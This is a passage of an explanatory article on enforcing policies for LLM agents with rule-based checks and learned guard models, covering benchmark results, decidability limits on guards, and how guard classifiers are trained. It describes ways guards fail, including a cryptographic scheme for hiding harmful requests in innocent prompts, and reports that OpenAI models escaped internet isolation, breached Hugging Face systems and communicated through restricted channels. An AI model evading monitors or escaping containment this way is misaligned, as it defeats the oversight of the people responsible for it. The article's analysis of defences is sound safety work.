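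CAR-bench's own score for following the policy, judged partly by a language model, provides a partly independent check. That score rose from 0.83 to 0.97. The remaining 0.03 may come from the one requirement that rules couldn't enforce, from errors by the judge, or from gaps in the rules.

The violation rates without rules are more informative. GPT-5 was given the airline's policy and still broke an enforceable requirement in a fifth of its runs. In another tenth, the researchers couldn't determine whether it had. Newer models probably do better, but Reddy and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 still triggered at least one of their four airline rules in 43 of 250 runs.

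The study gives stronger evidence that the rules did not reduce task success than that they increased it. On the airline benchmark, GPT-4o went from 18 to 24 completed tasks out of 50 and GPT-5 from 34 to 35, but neither change was statistically significant. The gain on CAR-bench was significant. The gain on MedAgentBench was also significant, but only compared with a version in which the agent had eight ready-made tools. In the benchmark's original design, the agent composes its own web requests, and it succeeded in 64% of tasks without any rules. The guarded agent's 67% is not a significant improvement over that (p = 0.27).

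Reddy and colleagues repeated each airline task more times. Their four rules raised the success rate of the small, now old model GPT-4o mini from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs per condition. A second round with 750 runs per condition gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points, and there was no second round. *NOMOS* found a rise from 39.2% to 47.6%. That gain was significant only under a stricter count, which credits a task only if the agent completes it in all of two, three or four attempts.

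Blocking an agent's actions can help it finish its work. After reading the transcripts, Hong and colleagues suggest that this is because a blocked call keeps the agent from ending with a wrong result, and the error message shows which requirement it broke, so it can try something else. Without a rule, the agent often gets no such signal. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool had reported an error. Feedback isn't always enough. In one task, the same rule kept blocking the agent, and it failed all five times.

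The gain probably also depends on the choice of tasks. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), the correct response in 24 of the 50 airline tasks is to refuse, and the other 26 call for a change to a booking. When nearly half the customers want something forbidden, blocking forbidden changes will often produce the right answer. Presumably far fewer customers at a real airline make such requests, so the gain there would be smaller and false alarms would offset more of it. Rules also add little when the tools already enforce them. The tools in the benchmark's simulated shop already reject most forbidden calls, and neither *NOMOS* nor Reddy and colleagues found a significant change there.

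### Requirements that code can't check

The 33 requirements that Hong and colleagues couldn't enforce fall into four groups. Some concern persona and style, such as requiring a medical assistant to stay neutral. Others forbid the agent to make things up. For example, the airline's agent may give only information that came from the user or the tools, but a rule can't compare a freely worded sentence with everything the agent has read.

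Another group of rules prescribes a procedure. For example, an agent booking a flight must ask for the customer's details before the trip's details. Temporal logic can constrain the order of tool calls, but these steps take place in conversation, where code has no event to check. The last group requires common sense. For example, the airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and deciding whether a customer has done so takes judgment.

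Developers can often rewrite such a requirement so that code can check it. For the booking procedure, Hong and colleagues suggest a stricter form in which the developer splits the agent in two, and the part that handles the trip starts only after the other has collected the customer's details. This requires a different architecture, but the order of the steps no longer depends on the agent's judgement.

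For compensation, the study proposes a looser but more precise rule, which blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". An earlier version of the study only required the customer to mention the word, so "I'm not after compensation, I just want my suitcase" would unlock the tools. The newer rule rejects "I want compensation" because the message contains other words. Neither version unlocks the tools for a customer who writes "you owe me for the hotel". The newer rule is therefore looser than the policy for some customers and stricter for others, but its errors are easy to predict. The airline could avoid most of them by telling customers which word to type.

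Rules stricter than the written policy also complicate measurement, because they block some calls that the policy permits. *LEANGUARD* (2026) covers the three customer-service policies of *τ²-Bench* with 45 rules in 583 lines of code. Two of the rules, `modify_once` and `stable_identity`, are stricter than the written policy, so *LEANGUARD* counts the calls they block separately.

### Wrong rules

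A deterministic rule can be consistently wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared each call their rules blocked with a reference solution for the task. The cancellation rule was right in all 161 of its blocks. The baggage rule, which was meant to stop agents from mispricing bags or removing them against policy, was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks. A bug in a rule for the simulated shop blocked the agent's corrected second attempts, which the shop's own tool would have accepted.

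That audit could find only false alarms, because a miss leaves no blocked call to examine. To find misses, someone has to write test cases with known answers, even when a language model drafted the rules. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested 16 airline rules written by a model, and they gave the expected verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written tests.

Developers also have to decide what happens when a rule crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the tool call proceed, to avoid extra false alarms. That is reasonable in an experiment on task success, but an attacker who found an input that crashed the cancellation rule could cancel anything. A robot's gate switch, by contrast, stops the motors if its wire breaks.

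### Missing cases

A set of rules can leave a gap even when each rule is correct. Suppose an airline allows upgrades, and a customer holds an economy ticket that he isn't allowed to cancel. The agent upgrades him to business class, which the upgrade rule permits. It then cancels the ticket, which the cancellation rule permits because business class tickets can always be cancelled. Both calls pass their checks, but the airline never meant to allow this cancellation.

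Saltzer and Schroeder explain why such gaps are hard to rule out. A secure system must prevent *all* unauthorised use, and to prove that it does, someone must show that they have anticipated every possible threat. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend fail-safe defaults, which deny access unless a rule permits it. The airline's software would then block every tool call that no rule allowed. A forgotten case would lead to a refusal, and a customer would soon complain. If the software instead allows everything that no rule forbids, a forgotten case lets a bad call through, and that may go unnoticed for a long time.

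This default doesn't help when a rule lacks the facts it needs. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a guard that can only allow or refuse an action must decide as soon as the agent proposes it. Whether the action is authorised often depends on what the user intended, which nobody wrote down beforehand, so the guard has to err towards either refusing legitimate work or allowing attacks. Computer scientists have proved that, for some policies, no guard of this type can avoid both errors.

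### Routes that no rule covers

Even a correct and complete set of rules needs complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They explicitly include start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance because designers tend to think only about normal operation. Meta's account-recovery tool violated this principle when a separate code path skipped a working comparison.

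By the same principle, the software shouldn't rely on the results of earlier checks. If the airline's software checks at the start of a conversation that a flight hasn't left, and the agent cancels the ticket an hour later, the flight may have left by then. The software has to check the current record immediately before the cancellation.

The guard in *Causality Laundering* (2026) checks every tool call because it is the only connection between the language model and the server that runs the tools. It runs as a separate process, so the agent can't change its rules, and its layers are simple enough to test one at a time. Security engineers call a component with these three properties a reference monitor.

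The airline's agent is easy to guard like this because it can act only through a handful of tools. An agent that can run any program and browse the web can reach the outside in many ways that a rule on its email tool doesn't cover. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, models in an internal security test got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also reached other outside systems. Investigators later found that agents whose web posting was restricted had still used more than ten websites to communicate, according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*.

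One remedy is to remove routes to a forbidden action instead of guarding them. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access it needs for its job. If the airline's agent never has to print passenger lists, the developer can leave that tool out and needs no rule for it. Hong and colleagues criticise the benchmarks on similar grounds, since a check inside the airline's cancellation tool would stop forbidden cancellations for every caller.

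*Agenra* formally proves properties of the core that checks each call, but the guarantee still relies on the unproved code that carries calls to the core, on the developers' description of each tool, and on the tools behaving as described. If `cancel_ticket` also cancels the return flight and its description doesn't mention this, the core will approve the call without checking that effect against any rule.

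## Which rules any guard can enforce without error

The proof in *Agenra* covers one program and the rules its developers gave it. In more general theory, whether any guard could enforce a policy without error depends on whether the policy is decidable, a term from the mathematics of computing.

### Decidable and undecidable questions

A question about texts is decidable if some program can take any text and always finish with the right answer. "Does this message contain the word 'refund'?" is decidable because a program can check the message letter by letter. A question is still decidable even if the program needs a thousand years to answer it.

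Some precise questions are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case. The best known is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936. If a checker could always answer it, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text. The program would then loop forever if the answer was "it finishes" and stop if the answer was "it never finishes", so the checker would be wrong about that program.

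Confirming that a program finishes is easier than confirming that it never will, because someone can run it until it finishes. A program that is still running after a year might finish tomorrow, so waiting never confirms that it won't. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) applies this to a gatekeeper who must approve programs that an AI assistant writes. One of his examples, adapted here to the airline, checks the even numbers from 4 upward and cancels every ticket if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, unsettled since 1742, is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below $4 \times 10^{18}$, so any test run of reasonable length will look harmless. To certify that the program is safe, the gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture.

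### The theorem and its proof

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) treats a policy as a set of forbidden texts, and a guard as a program that receives a prompt and the model's output and always finishes with "block" or "pass". A guard can avoid all misses by blocking everything, or all false alarms by passing everything. An exact guard makes neither kind of error. The paper proves that if the guarded model can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

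One direction is immediate. If a program can decide whether any text is forbidden, that program can serve as the exact guard.

For the other direction, suppose that an exact guard exists. The proof uses it to decide whether an arbitrary text $w$ is forbidden:

1. The guard needs a prompt as well as an output, so look for a prompt that can lead the model to produce $w$. Go through all combinations of prompts and random choices in a fixed order, and run the model on each.
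2. This search must end, because the model can produce every text.
3. Give the guard the prompt and $w$.
4. The guard never errs on the model's outputs, so it blocks $w$ exactly when $w$ is forbidden.

The procedure always finishes with the right answer, which means that the policy is decidable. An undecidable policy therefore has no exact guard.

Every guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many outputs. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could correct those errors with a list of exceptions, and the result would be an exact guard, which an undecidable policy can't have. A guard with no misses therefore blocks infinitely many permitted texts, and a guard with no false alarms passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

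The proof doesn't depend on how the guard works inside. A guard that is itself a language model faces the same limit as a list of rules, and a bigger model or more training can't remove it. Randomness can't remove it either, because any randomized guard for an undecidable policy is wrong at least half the time on some output.

Amer and colleagues also show that nobody can write an inspector, a program that reads any guard's code and always determines whether the guard has misses. This holds for every policy that forbids infinitely many texts, even a decidable one. For any program $P$, an engineer can build a guard that passes a text exactly when $P$ finishes within as many steps as the text has characters. If $P$ never finishes, the guard blocks everything and has no misses. If $P$ finishes, the guard passes every sufficiently long text, including some forbidden ones. An inspector that could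 judge every such guard would therefore solve the halting problem. Engineers can still prove properties of a particular guard.

### Wording, truth, behaviour and effect

A ban on particular phrasings is decidable. It can cover a list of phrases, a pattern such as 16 digits in a row, or a word in a certain context, such as "refund" when "policy" doesn't immediately follow it. The check takes one step per character. But the guard is exact only about the rule as written, so blocking "passenger" because it contains "ass" doesn't count as an error.

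A rule that bans every false statement of arithmetic and permits every true one is undecidable. These statements are about whole numbers and may use addition, multiplication and phrases such as "for every number". If a guard could enforce the rule without error, a program could run it on every statement in turn and list those that pass. But Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931 implies that no program can list all the true statements and no false ones. Truth is decidable if the statements can use addition but not multiplication.

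An airline's facts can be looked up. For example, a finite timetable shows whether a flight leaves at nine. So Gödel's theorem doesn't explain why Hong and colleagues found no rule that stops an agent from making things up.

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program complies with a policy based purely on behaviour. This holds for every such policy that forbids some programs and permits others. Rice's theorem concerns the results that programs return. Amer and colleagues restate it for the actions that programs take, since a program can do harm without returning a result.

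Suppose the airline's agent writes scripts, and the policy forbids any script that would ever cancel all bookings. Take any program $P$ and write a script that first runs $P$, without letting it touch the bookings, and then cancels all of them. The script breaks the policy exactly when $P$ finishes, so an exact guard for scripts would solve the halting problem. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds that no finite blacklist can catch every dangerous program, because there are infinitely many. (Adding a pointless line to a dangerous script already gives a new one.)

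Developers can avoid the limits set by Rice's theorem by restricting which scripts are allowed. If every script must finish within a number of steps that the guard can calculate from the script's text, the guard can run each script in isolation and see what it does. Requiring a particular format doesn't help if scripts in that format can still carry out any computation.

The last policy that Amer and colleagues consider forbids messages that would lead the recipient to do something harmful. They prove that this policy is undecidable for an idealised recipient who can be sent any program and will carry it out exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Such a recipient is in effect a computer, so the proof is nearly the same as the one for scripts. People don't follow instructions this way, and the paper says explicitly that it proves nothing about persuasion. The theorem therefore doesn't show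 that it is hard to predict whether a customer will act on bad advice, though it may well be.

### Stopping an action when the program attempts it

A guard that reads a script before it runs has to predict what the script will do, while a check on the booking tool can refuse a `cancel_ticket` call when the script makes it. Amer and colleagues call the second kind of guard a monitor, and prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if a program can decide, for any finite sequence of actions, whether that sequence already breaks the policy.

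To enforce a ban on a list of named actions, a monitor only has to compare the program's next action with the list. It stops every listed action and never interrupts a program that doesn't attempt one. The airline could run the Goldbach script under such a monitor indefinitely without anyone having to settle the conjecture.

A monitor can also apply rules that depend on what has already happened, like the airline's rule that the customer must log in first. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a program that may not send messages after it has read a file. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant that handles email and payments and may not transfer more than a fixed amount to any recipient in a day. To enforce this limit exactly, the monitor needs a running total for each recipient and a clock it can trust.

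To enforce a rule without error, a monitor must observe every action, which is the complete mediation discussed earlier, and be able to stop each forbidden one. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a rule against logging in for three time units after a failure, because it can count the ticks and refuse logins until then. It can't enforce a rule that the system must deliver something within three time units of a request, because it can't stop the deadline from passing.

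Schneider showed that a monitor that can only stop programs can enforce only safety properties. These are policies that a program breaks at a definite moment, after which nothing it does can repair the breach. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because a customer who has waited a month may still get one. Confidentiality is not a safety property either, because whether an output reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have produced if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. Monitors that protect secrets therefore enforce a stricter policy, which can also block harmless actions.

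Which rules a guard can enforce also depends on whether it can delay an action. Suppose every payment must eventually have a confirmation. Software that can hold a payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce this rule. But Ray points out that a guard that must immediately allow or refuse an irreversible payment can't enforce it without misses or false alarms.

Interception also stops being exact when the harm lies in the content the agent delivers. In Ray's example, the assistant may not email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. The monitor can check the address against the list without error, but a fallible person or program has to judge whether the body of the email contains personal data. This judgment is difficult in practice, though the example doesn't prove it undecidable. Amer and colleagues prove that the monitor's task is undecidable when the policy itself is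 undecidable. Delivering a text breaks such a policy exactly when the text is forbidden, so the monitor has to decide whether the text is forbidden just before delivery.

If an airline's AI agent emails a script to a customer, no monitor at the airline can determine in every case whether the script is harmful. A monitor on the customer's computer could still stop a named action when the script attempts it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its proof about a rule-based checker for tool calls. If every call passes through the checker, the model cannot make an unauthorised action run, whatever it writes, but it may still recommend that action to the user. A chatbot without tools only delivers text, so a monitor has no named action to stop.

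### What the theorem leaves open

The preprint by Amer and colleagues, marked version 0.1, rests on known theorems by Turing, Gödel, Rice and Schneider. They acknowledge that several of their results are close to older ones. In 2006, for instance, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider showed that analysing programs before they run can exactly enforce only decidable policies. The main proof is short enough to check, so the lack of peer review matters less than whether the assumptions fit real systems.

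The theorem's assumption that a model can produce every finite text doesn't hold for real language models, because they stop at some maximum length. The number of possible outputs is then finite, and a table with the right verdict for each would be an exact guard. Nobody could write that table, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about $10^{470}$ possible outputs of just 100 pieces. A particular system may have a much more compact exact guard, which the theorem doesn't rule out. For an undecidable policy, though, no single method can produce the correct guard for every length limit.

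A time limit on programs has a similar effect. If a script can run for at most $T$ steps, a guard can run it for $T$ steps in isolation and see whether it does anything forbidden. Pérez-Acle proves that no guard that is always right can be much faster than this on every script, even if it reads the script instead of running it. The proof again uses a script that runs the guard on itself and, if the verdict arrives before time runs out, does the opposite of what the guard predicted. Such scripts seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. In Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, short tests usually gave the right answer.

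The theorem also sets no minimum on a guard's average error, since infinitely many errors can still be very rare in use. For any model, some finite set of texts accounts for more than, say, 99.9% of its outputs. A guard that passes the permitted texts in that set and blocks everything else has no misses, and it blocks a permitted output less than 0.1% of the time. Building this guard would require sorting the set correctly first, which no general procedure can do for an undecidable policy. But the theorem doesn't rule out a very accurate guard, so how often real guards err is an empirical question.

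A guard with a low average error rate may still allow large losses if attackers choose the inputs. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound on these losses. If a fraction $\alpha$ of uses come from attackers, an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability $\sigma$, and each such output costs at least $\lambda$, the expected loss per use is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$. With made-up values of 1 in 1,000 for $\alpha$, one half for $\sigma$ and \$10,000 for $\lambda$, that is \$5 per use, however accurate the guard is for other users. They recommend that a ban defined by meaning or effect state the error rate it tolerates and the kinds of use and attacker it assumes.

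An operator can also choose not to classify every program. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper may only need a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The list can include or omit other harmless programs. At the airline, the list might consist of scripts the agent assembles from a few approved templates, which would be enough if the templates cover the work customers need.

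### Filters that would take too long

Even a decidable policy can take too much computation to enforce. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study guards, which they call filters, that have to run in a reasonable time. Their main result is a proof that, if time-lock puzzles exist, there are models for which no prompt filter much faster than the model can work. They consider fast filters the realistic case, because a filter as powerful as the model could replace it and would raise the same doubts about whether anyone should trust it.

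A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set, large number of steps to solve, and using many computers at once doesn't help. In one kind, the solver must find $r^{2^t} \bmod n$, the remainder after squaring $r$ a total of $t$ times and dividing by $n$. With $r = 2$, $t = 10$ and $n = 77$, the solver squares ten times, keeping only the remainder at each step, and gets 16. The creator knows that $77 = 7 \times 11$ and can take a shortcut. The exponent $2^{10} = 1024$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by $6 \times 10 = 60$, so the answer is $2^4 = 16$. The shortcut saves little work here but a great deal when the primes have hundreds of digits and $t$ is in the billions.

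In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. The attacker feeds them to a program that writes innocent prompts, using random bits to choose the words. The prompt it produces reads like any other innocent one. The model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. A filter that lacks the time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

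Ball and colleagues prove four further results, each with its own assumption:

| What the filter checks | Filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, when the attacker and the model share a secret key | All that run in polynomial time | One-way functions exist |
| Prompts, when the model has a public key | All that run in polynomial time | Public-key encryption exists |
| Outputs | All efficient ones, including some that run longer than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
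| Prompts, which the filter may also rewrite | Efficient ones limited to certain kinds of edit | Some watermark for text survives those edits |

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, which is the usual definition of a feasible computation. Nobody has proved that one-way functions or public-key encryption exist in this sense, but internet security already depends on both.

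The models in these proofs are contrived, as Ball and colleagues concede. Someone would have to build a model that looks for hidden requests and carries them out. The result on outputs also depends on an unusual standard of harm, under which a text is harmful because of a message locked inside it. Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, and cite the theft of more than \$60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. But they prove only that filters fail for some models, not for the ones people use, which is too little to support their conclusion that external filters can't make a model safe. A milder form of the problem is more plausible, in which a small guard can't read a cipher or a language that the large model understands.

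The results about prompts also don't apply to a monitor that stops named actions. If the hidden request is to cancel a stranger's flight, the model still has to call `cancel_ticket`, and the check on that tool receives the same call whether or not anyone could read the prompt.

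## How a model is used as a guard, and why the practice spread

Many airlines refuse to help passengers sedate a pet for a flight, because a drugged animal can have trouble breathing in the hold. Suppose one airline adds this ban to its chatbot's policy, and a customer writes, "What can I slip the dog so he sleeps till Lisbon?" The message names no drug and contains no word like "sedate", so a blocklist would have to ban a word like "dog" or "sleeps" to stop it. A learned guard can block it because its underlying model was trained on enough text to capture what people usually mean by such a sentence.

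### From a message to a decision

The guard's software first assembles one long text. It contains an instruction to classify, the policy, the conversation so far, and a request to answer "safe" or "unsafe". A language model works by assigning a score, called a logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software takes the logits of the two labels, $z_u$ for "unsafe" and $z_s$ for "safe", and ignores the rest. The softmax formula turns them into a probability:

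$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u} + e^{z_s}}.$$

Suppose the message about the dog gets $z_u = 2.1$ and $z_s = 0.9$. Then $e^{2.1}$ is about 8.17 and $e^{0.9}$ about 2.46, so the probability is $8.17 / 10.63$, or 0.77. The guard blocks the message if the threshold is 0.5 and lets it through if the threshold is 0.8. "Any tips for helping the dog sleep till Lisbon?" might get 0.4 and 1.9, which gives a probability of 0.18, and would pass at either threshold. The probability depends only on the difference between the two logits.

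Some guards have a single extra output $z$ in place of the two labels, and compute $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. This gives the same result as the softmax formula when $z = z_u - z_s$.

An operator can read a score of 0.77 as "77% of messages like this one break the policy" only if the guard is well calibrated, which the operator has to test separately.

Operators normally set the threshold by experiment. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two guards, one for prompts and one for answers, that Anthropic trained to stop requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts while false alarms stayed below fixed limits, including 5% on single questions from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

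### How developers train a guard

A general-purpose language model can act as a guard with only an instruction, but developers usually fine-tune it, adjusting its weights on labelled examples. For each example, the training software computes a loss, $-\ln P(\text{correct label})$, and changes the weights to reduce it. If a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.77 for the dog message, the loss is 0.26 when the correct label is "unsafe" and 1.46 when it is "safe", so the correction is larger in the second case.

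Fine-tuning lets a small model do the work of a bigger one. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to make their guards, and compared them with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with either instructions or 32 worked examples. In their automated tests, the fine-tuned guards blocked more attacks, added fewer refusals and needed less computation.

The labels originally came from people, who are slow and sometimes wrong. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IntentionReasoner*, collected about 163,000 distinct queries from public datasets and judged that roughly 3% of the original labels were mistaken. Developers now get most additional labels from other models. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a training set of more than 1.19 million human-labelled and synthetic examples. Several Qwen models voted on labels for the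 unlabelled items. When the team checked this method on a small human-labelled set, the results matched the human labels well but not perfectly. Errors that the voting models share will therefore end up in the guard.

Models can also write the examples. Sharma and colleagues begin with a written policy, called a constitution, that lists forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A model without safety training writes questions for every entry on both lists, and then harmful and harmless answers to them. A model with safety training would refuse to write many of these, and the Qwen team used models that had not yet had safety training for the same reason. Another model removes any refusals. Software then creates more examples by translating the existing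 ones, rewording them and inserting them into known jailbreaks, and a further model generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. If the policy changes, the developer edits the lists and generates a new set of examples.

The permitted list is meant to limit false alarms. A guard whose training examples mention dogs and sleep only in forbidden requests will probably learn to block any request that mentions both. Developers therefore add harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones. The Qwen team pairs "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", so that the guard doesn't treat "How to make" as a sign of danger. The airline could pair the sedation question with "What can I feed the dog so he's full till Lisbon?" Sharma and colleagues also add large collections of ordinary queries that contractors supplied.

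### From word filters to guard models

For years, websites moderated text mainly with word lists and human moderators. In 2017 Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released Perspective, a trained classifier that scores how toxic a comment is. Such classifiers could detect insults that contained no listed word. But they covered only a few kinds of abuse, and early versions gave high scores to harmless sentences in which people said they were gay, because words like "gay" had appeared mostly in abusive training examples. OpenAI has offered developers a moderation service since 2022. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper describing IBM's own guard system, reports that OpenAI's service handles overt violations well but makes more mistakes when context matters.

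Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, was an early open guard built from a large language model. It labels text "safe" or "unsafe" and names the category of any harm. Meta designed it for conversations with an AI model, so it can check the user's request and the model's answer as separate tasks. Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard followed in 2024. By then, developers could use the same kind of model they were guarding to write training examples for the guard, which made new guards much cheaper to produce.

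The main argument for these guards is that they can respond to what a text means, even if nobody has listed its wording. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques they had left out of the training examples. The attempts used methods such as ciphers, translations and rewordings to ask for chemical-weapons information. The system refused more than 95% of them with the guards in place, compared with 14% with the model's safety training alone. Anthropic ran this test itself and used other models to judge the answers, but the gap is too large for grading errors to explain most of it.

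Another advantage of a learned guard is that it can work in many languages, but only if its developer has trained it on them. The *Qwen3Guard* report compares guards on harmful prompts in many languages using the F1 score, which combines the share of forbidden items that a guard blocks with the share of blocked items that were forbidden, and is 100 for a perfect guard. WildGuard scored 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. The largest Qwen guard, in its stricter setting, scored 92.1 and 88.4, and averaged 83.9 over 30 less common languages. The Qwen team had an interest in the result of its own comparison, but a difference of more than 70 points in Arabic is hard to dismiss.

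The third argument concerns tasks whose rules nobody can write in advance. Hong and colleagues found that rules could enforce most of the policy for an agent with a narrow job, like the airline's. But a coding assistant can run any command, and whether `delete` is the right one depends on what the user asked for earlier. A learned guard can at least take that request into account.

### Fixed categories and policies that operators can edit

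Most early guard models had a fixed set of categories, which their developers chose before training. *Qwen3Guard* has nine, including violence, self-harm and copyright violation. It comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and it is fast because its answer is just a few words long. IBM's system, OneShield, divides the work among many small detectors, such as one for health advice and another for personal data. The detectors run at the same time, so the total delay is as long as the slowest one takes. IBM can also retrain one detector without changing the others.

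The airline's ban on sedating pets doesn't clearly belong in any of the nine *Qwen3Guard* categories. To add a category, the airline would have to collect examples and retrain the guard. An operator who uses a ready-made guard also adopts its developer's opinion of what is harmful. One *Qwen3Guard* category covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions and historical events. On the *Qwen3Guard* team's own collection of politically sensitive Chinese prompts, its largest guard scored 88.6, and no competitor scored above 48.3. The gap probably reflects policy more than skill, since the other guards' developers had mostly not tried to block such prompts.

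Even within a category, operators set different limits, so the Qwen team added a third label, "controversial". To find controversial examples, the team trained one strict and one lenient guard on half of the data and ran both on the other half, then swapped the halves. It gave the new label to examples on which the strict and lenient guards disagreed. Operators can choose whether to block controversial items. On a test set with a strict policy, the largest guard scored 91.4 when it blocked them and 76.0 when it didn't. On a more permissive set from OpenAI, it scored 68.8 when it blocked them and 81.3 when it didn't. The report's headline averages use whichever setting did better on each set. An operator would need labelled examples of its own to know which setting to choose.

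Another approach is to let the operator write the policy. In October 2025 OpenAI released two guard models, with 120 and 20 billion parameters, that anyone can download and run. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the models classify text by interpreting a policy that the developer supplies with it. The airline could write a paragraph about sedating pets and have it in force within hours, without any training examples.

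This flexibility reduces accuracy and requires more computation. On an OpenAI test that applies several policies, the larger model was right 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. These scores depend heavily on how hard OpenAI made the test, so they are better evidence of which model is more accurate than of how often the guard would err at an airline. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. TechInformed notes that the computation and delay involved can make it impractical to run these models on all traffic. OpenAI uses a similar method internally and has devoted up to 16% of its total computing to safety reasoning in some recent launches, according to Maginative.

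### Reasoning before the verdict

Part of that overhead comes from reasoning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) explains that the gpt-oss-safeguard models write out their reasoning before they give a label, and that the developer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. A one-word verdict takes one step of text generation, and 200 tokens of reasoning before it add about 200 more, while the customer may be waiting. Wang and colleagues measure the added delay as the average response time with the guard minus the average without it.

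Reasoning is most useful for ambiguous messages. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) point out that developers often train a reasoning guard by giving a larger model the correct label and asking it to justify that label, so the guard learns to argue for one side. Their guard, ARBITER, makes the best case that a prompt is harmless, then the best case that it is harmful, and then compares the two. For the dog message, the harmless case might be that the customer wants a treat or a favourite toy to settle the dog. The harmful case would rest on the word "slip", which suggests that the dog isn't supposed to notice.

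ARBITER's training method also corrects an imbalance in ordinary fine-tuning, where every token counts equally, so a few hundred tokens of reasoning outweigh the single verdict token. Islam and colleagues average the loss separately for the reasoning, verdict, explanation and formatting, then take a weighted sum of the averages. They report better results than earlier guards on three test sets, but also say that reasoning guards as a group don't consistently beat guards that answer directly.

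A guard's written reasoning can sound plausible without being what produced its verdict, which limits its use for auditing the guard. ARBITER therefore also lists the words that made the prompt unsafe, and the researchers tested whether the verdict depends on those words.

A guard can also rewrite a borderline message instead of allowing or blocking it. The guard that Shen and colleagues built sorts queries into four levels, from completely harmless to completely harmful. It rejects outright only the completely harmful queries and can rewrite the rest, so the dog question might reach the chatbot as "How can I keep my dog calm on a flight without medication?" The customer would then get a useful answer to a slightly different question.

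Shen and colleagues report that the two larger versions of this guard never refused a harmless query. But they count only outright rejection as a refusal, so they don't penalize the guard for needlessly rewriting a harmless query. They also took training examples from the same collections as four of their six test sets, which makes those tests easier than live traffic.

### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

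Chatbots usually display an answer as the model generates it. If a guard can only check the complete answer, the user either waits at an empty screen or reads any harmful part before the guard can flag it. A streaming guard updates its score after every token, or every few tokens, and cuts off the answer when the score crosses a threshold.

The guard then has to judge unfinished text. Suppose an answer begins, "Some owners give the dog half a sleeping pill". It could continue with "and he'll be out for six hours" or with "which can stop his breathing in the hold". Sharma and colleagues train their guard to predict, at each token, the label of the complete text. The software can't resume an answer it has cut off, so only the highest score so far matters, and the training gradually shifts to that maximum.

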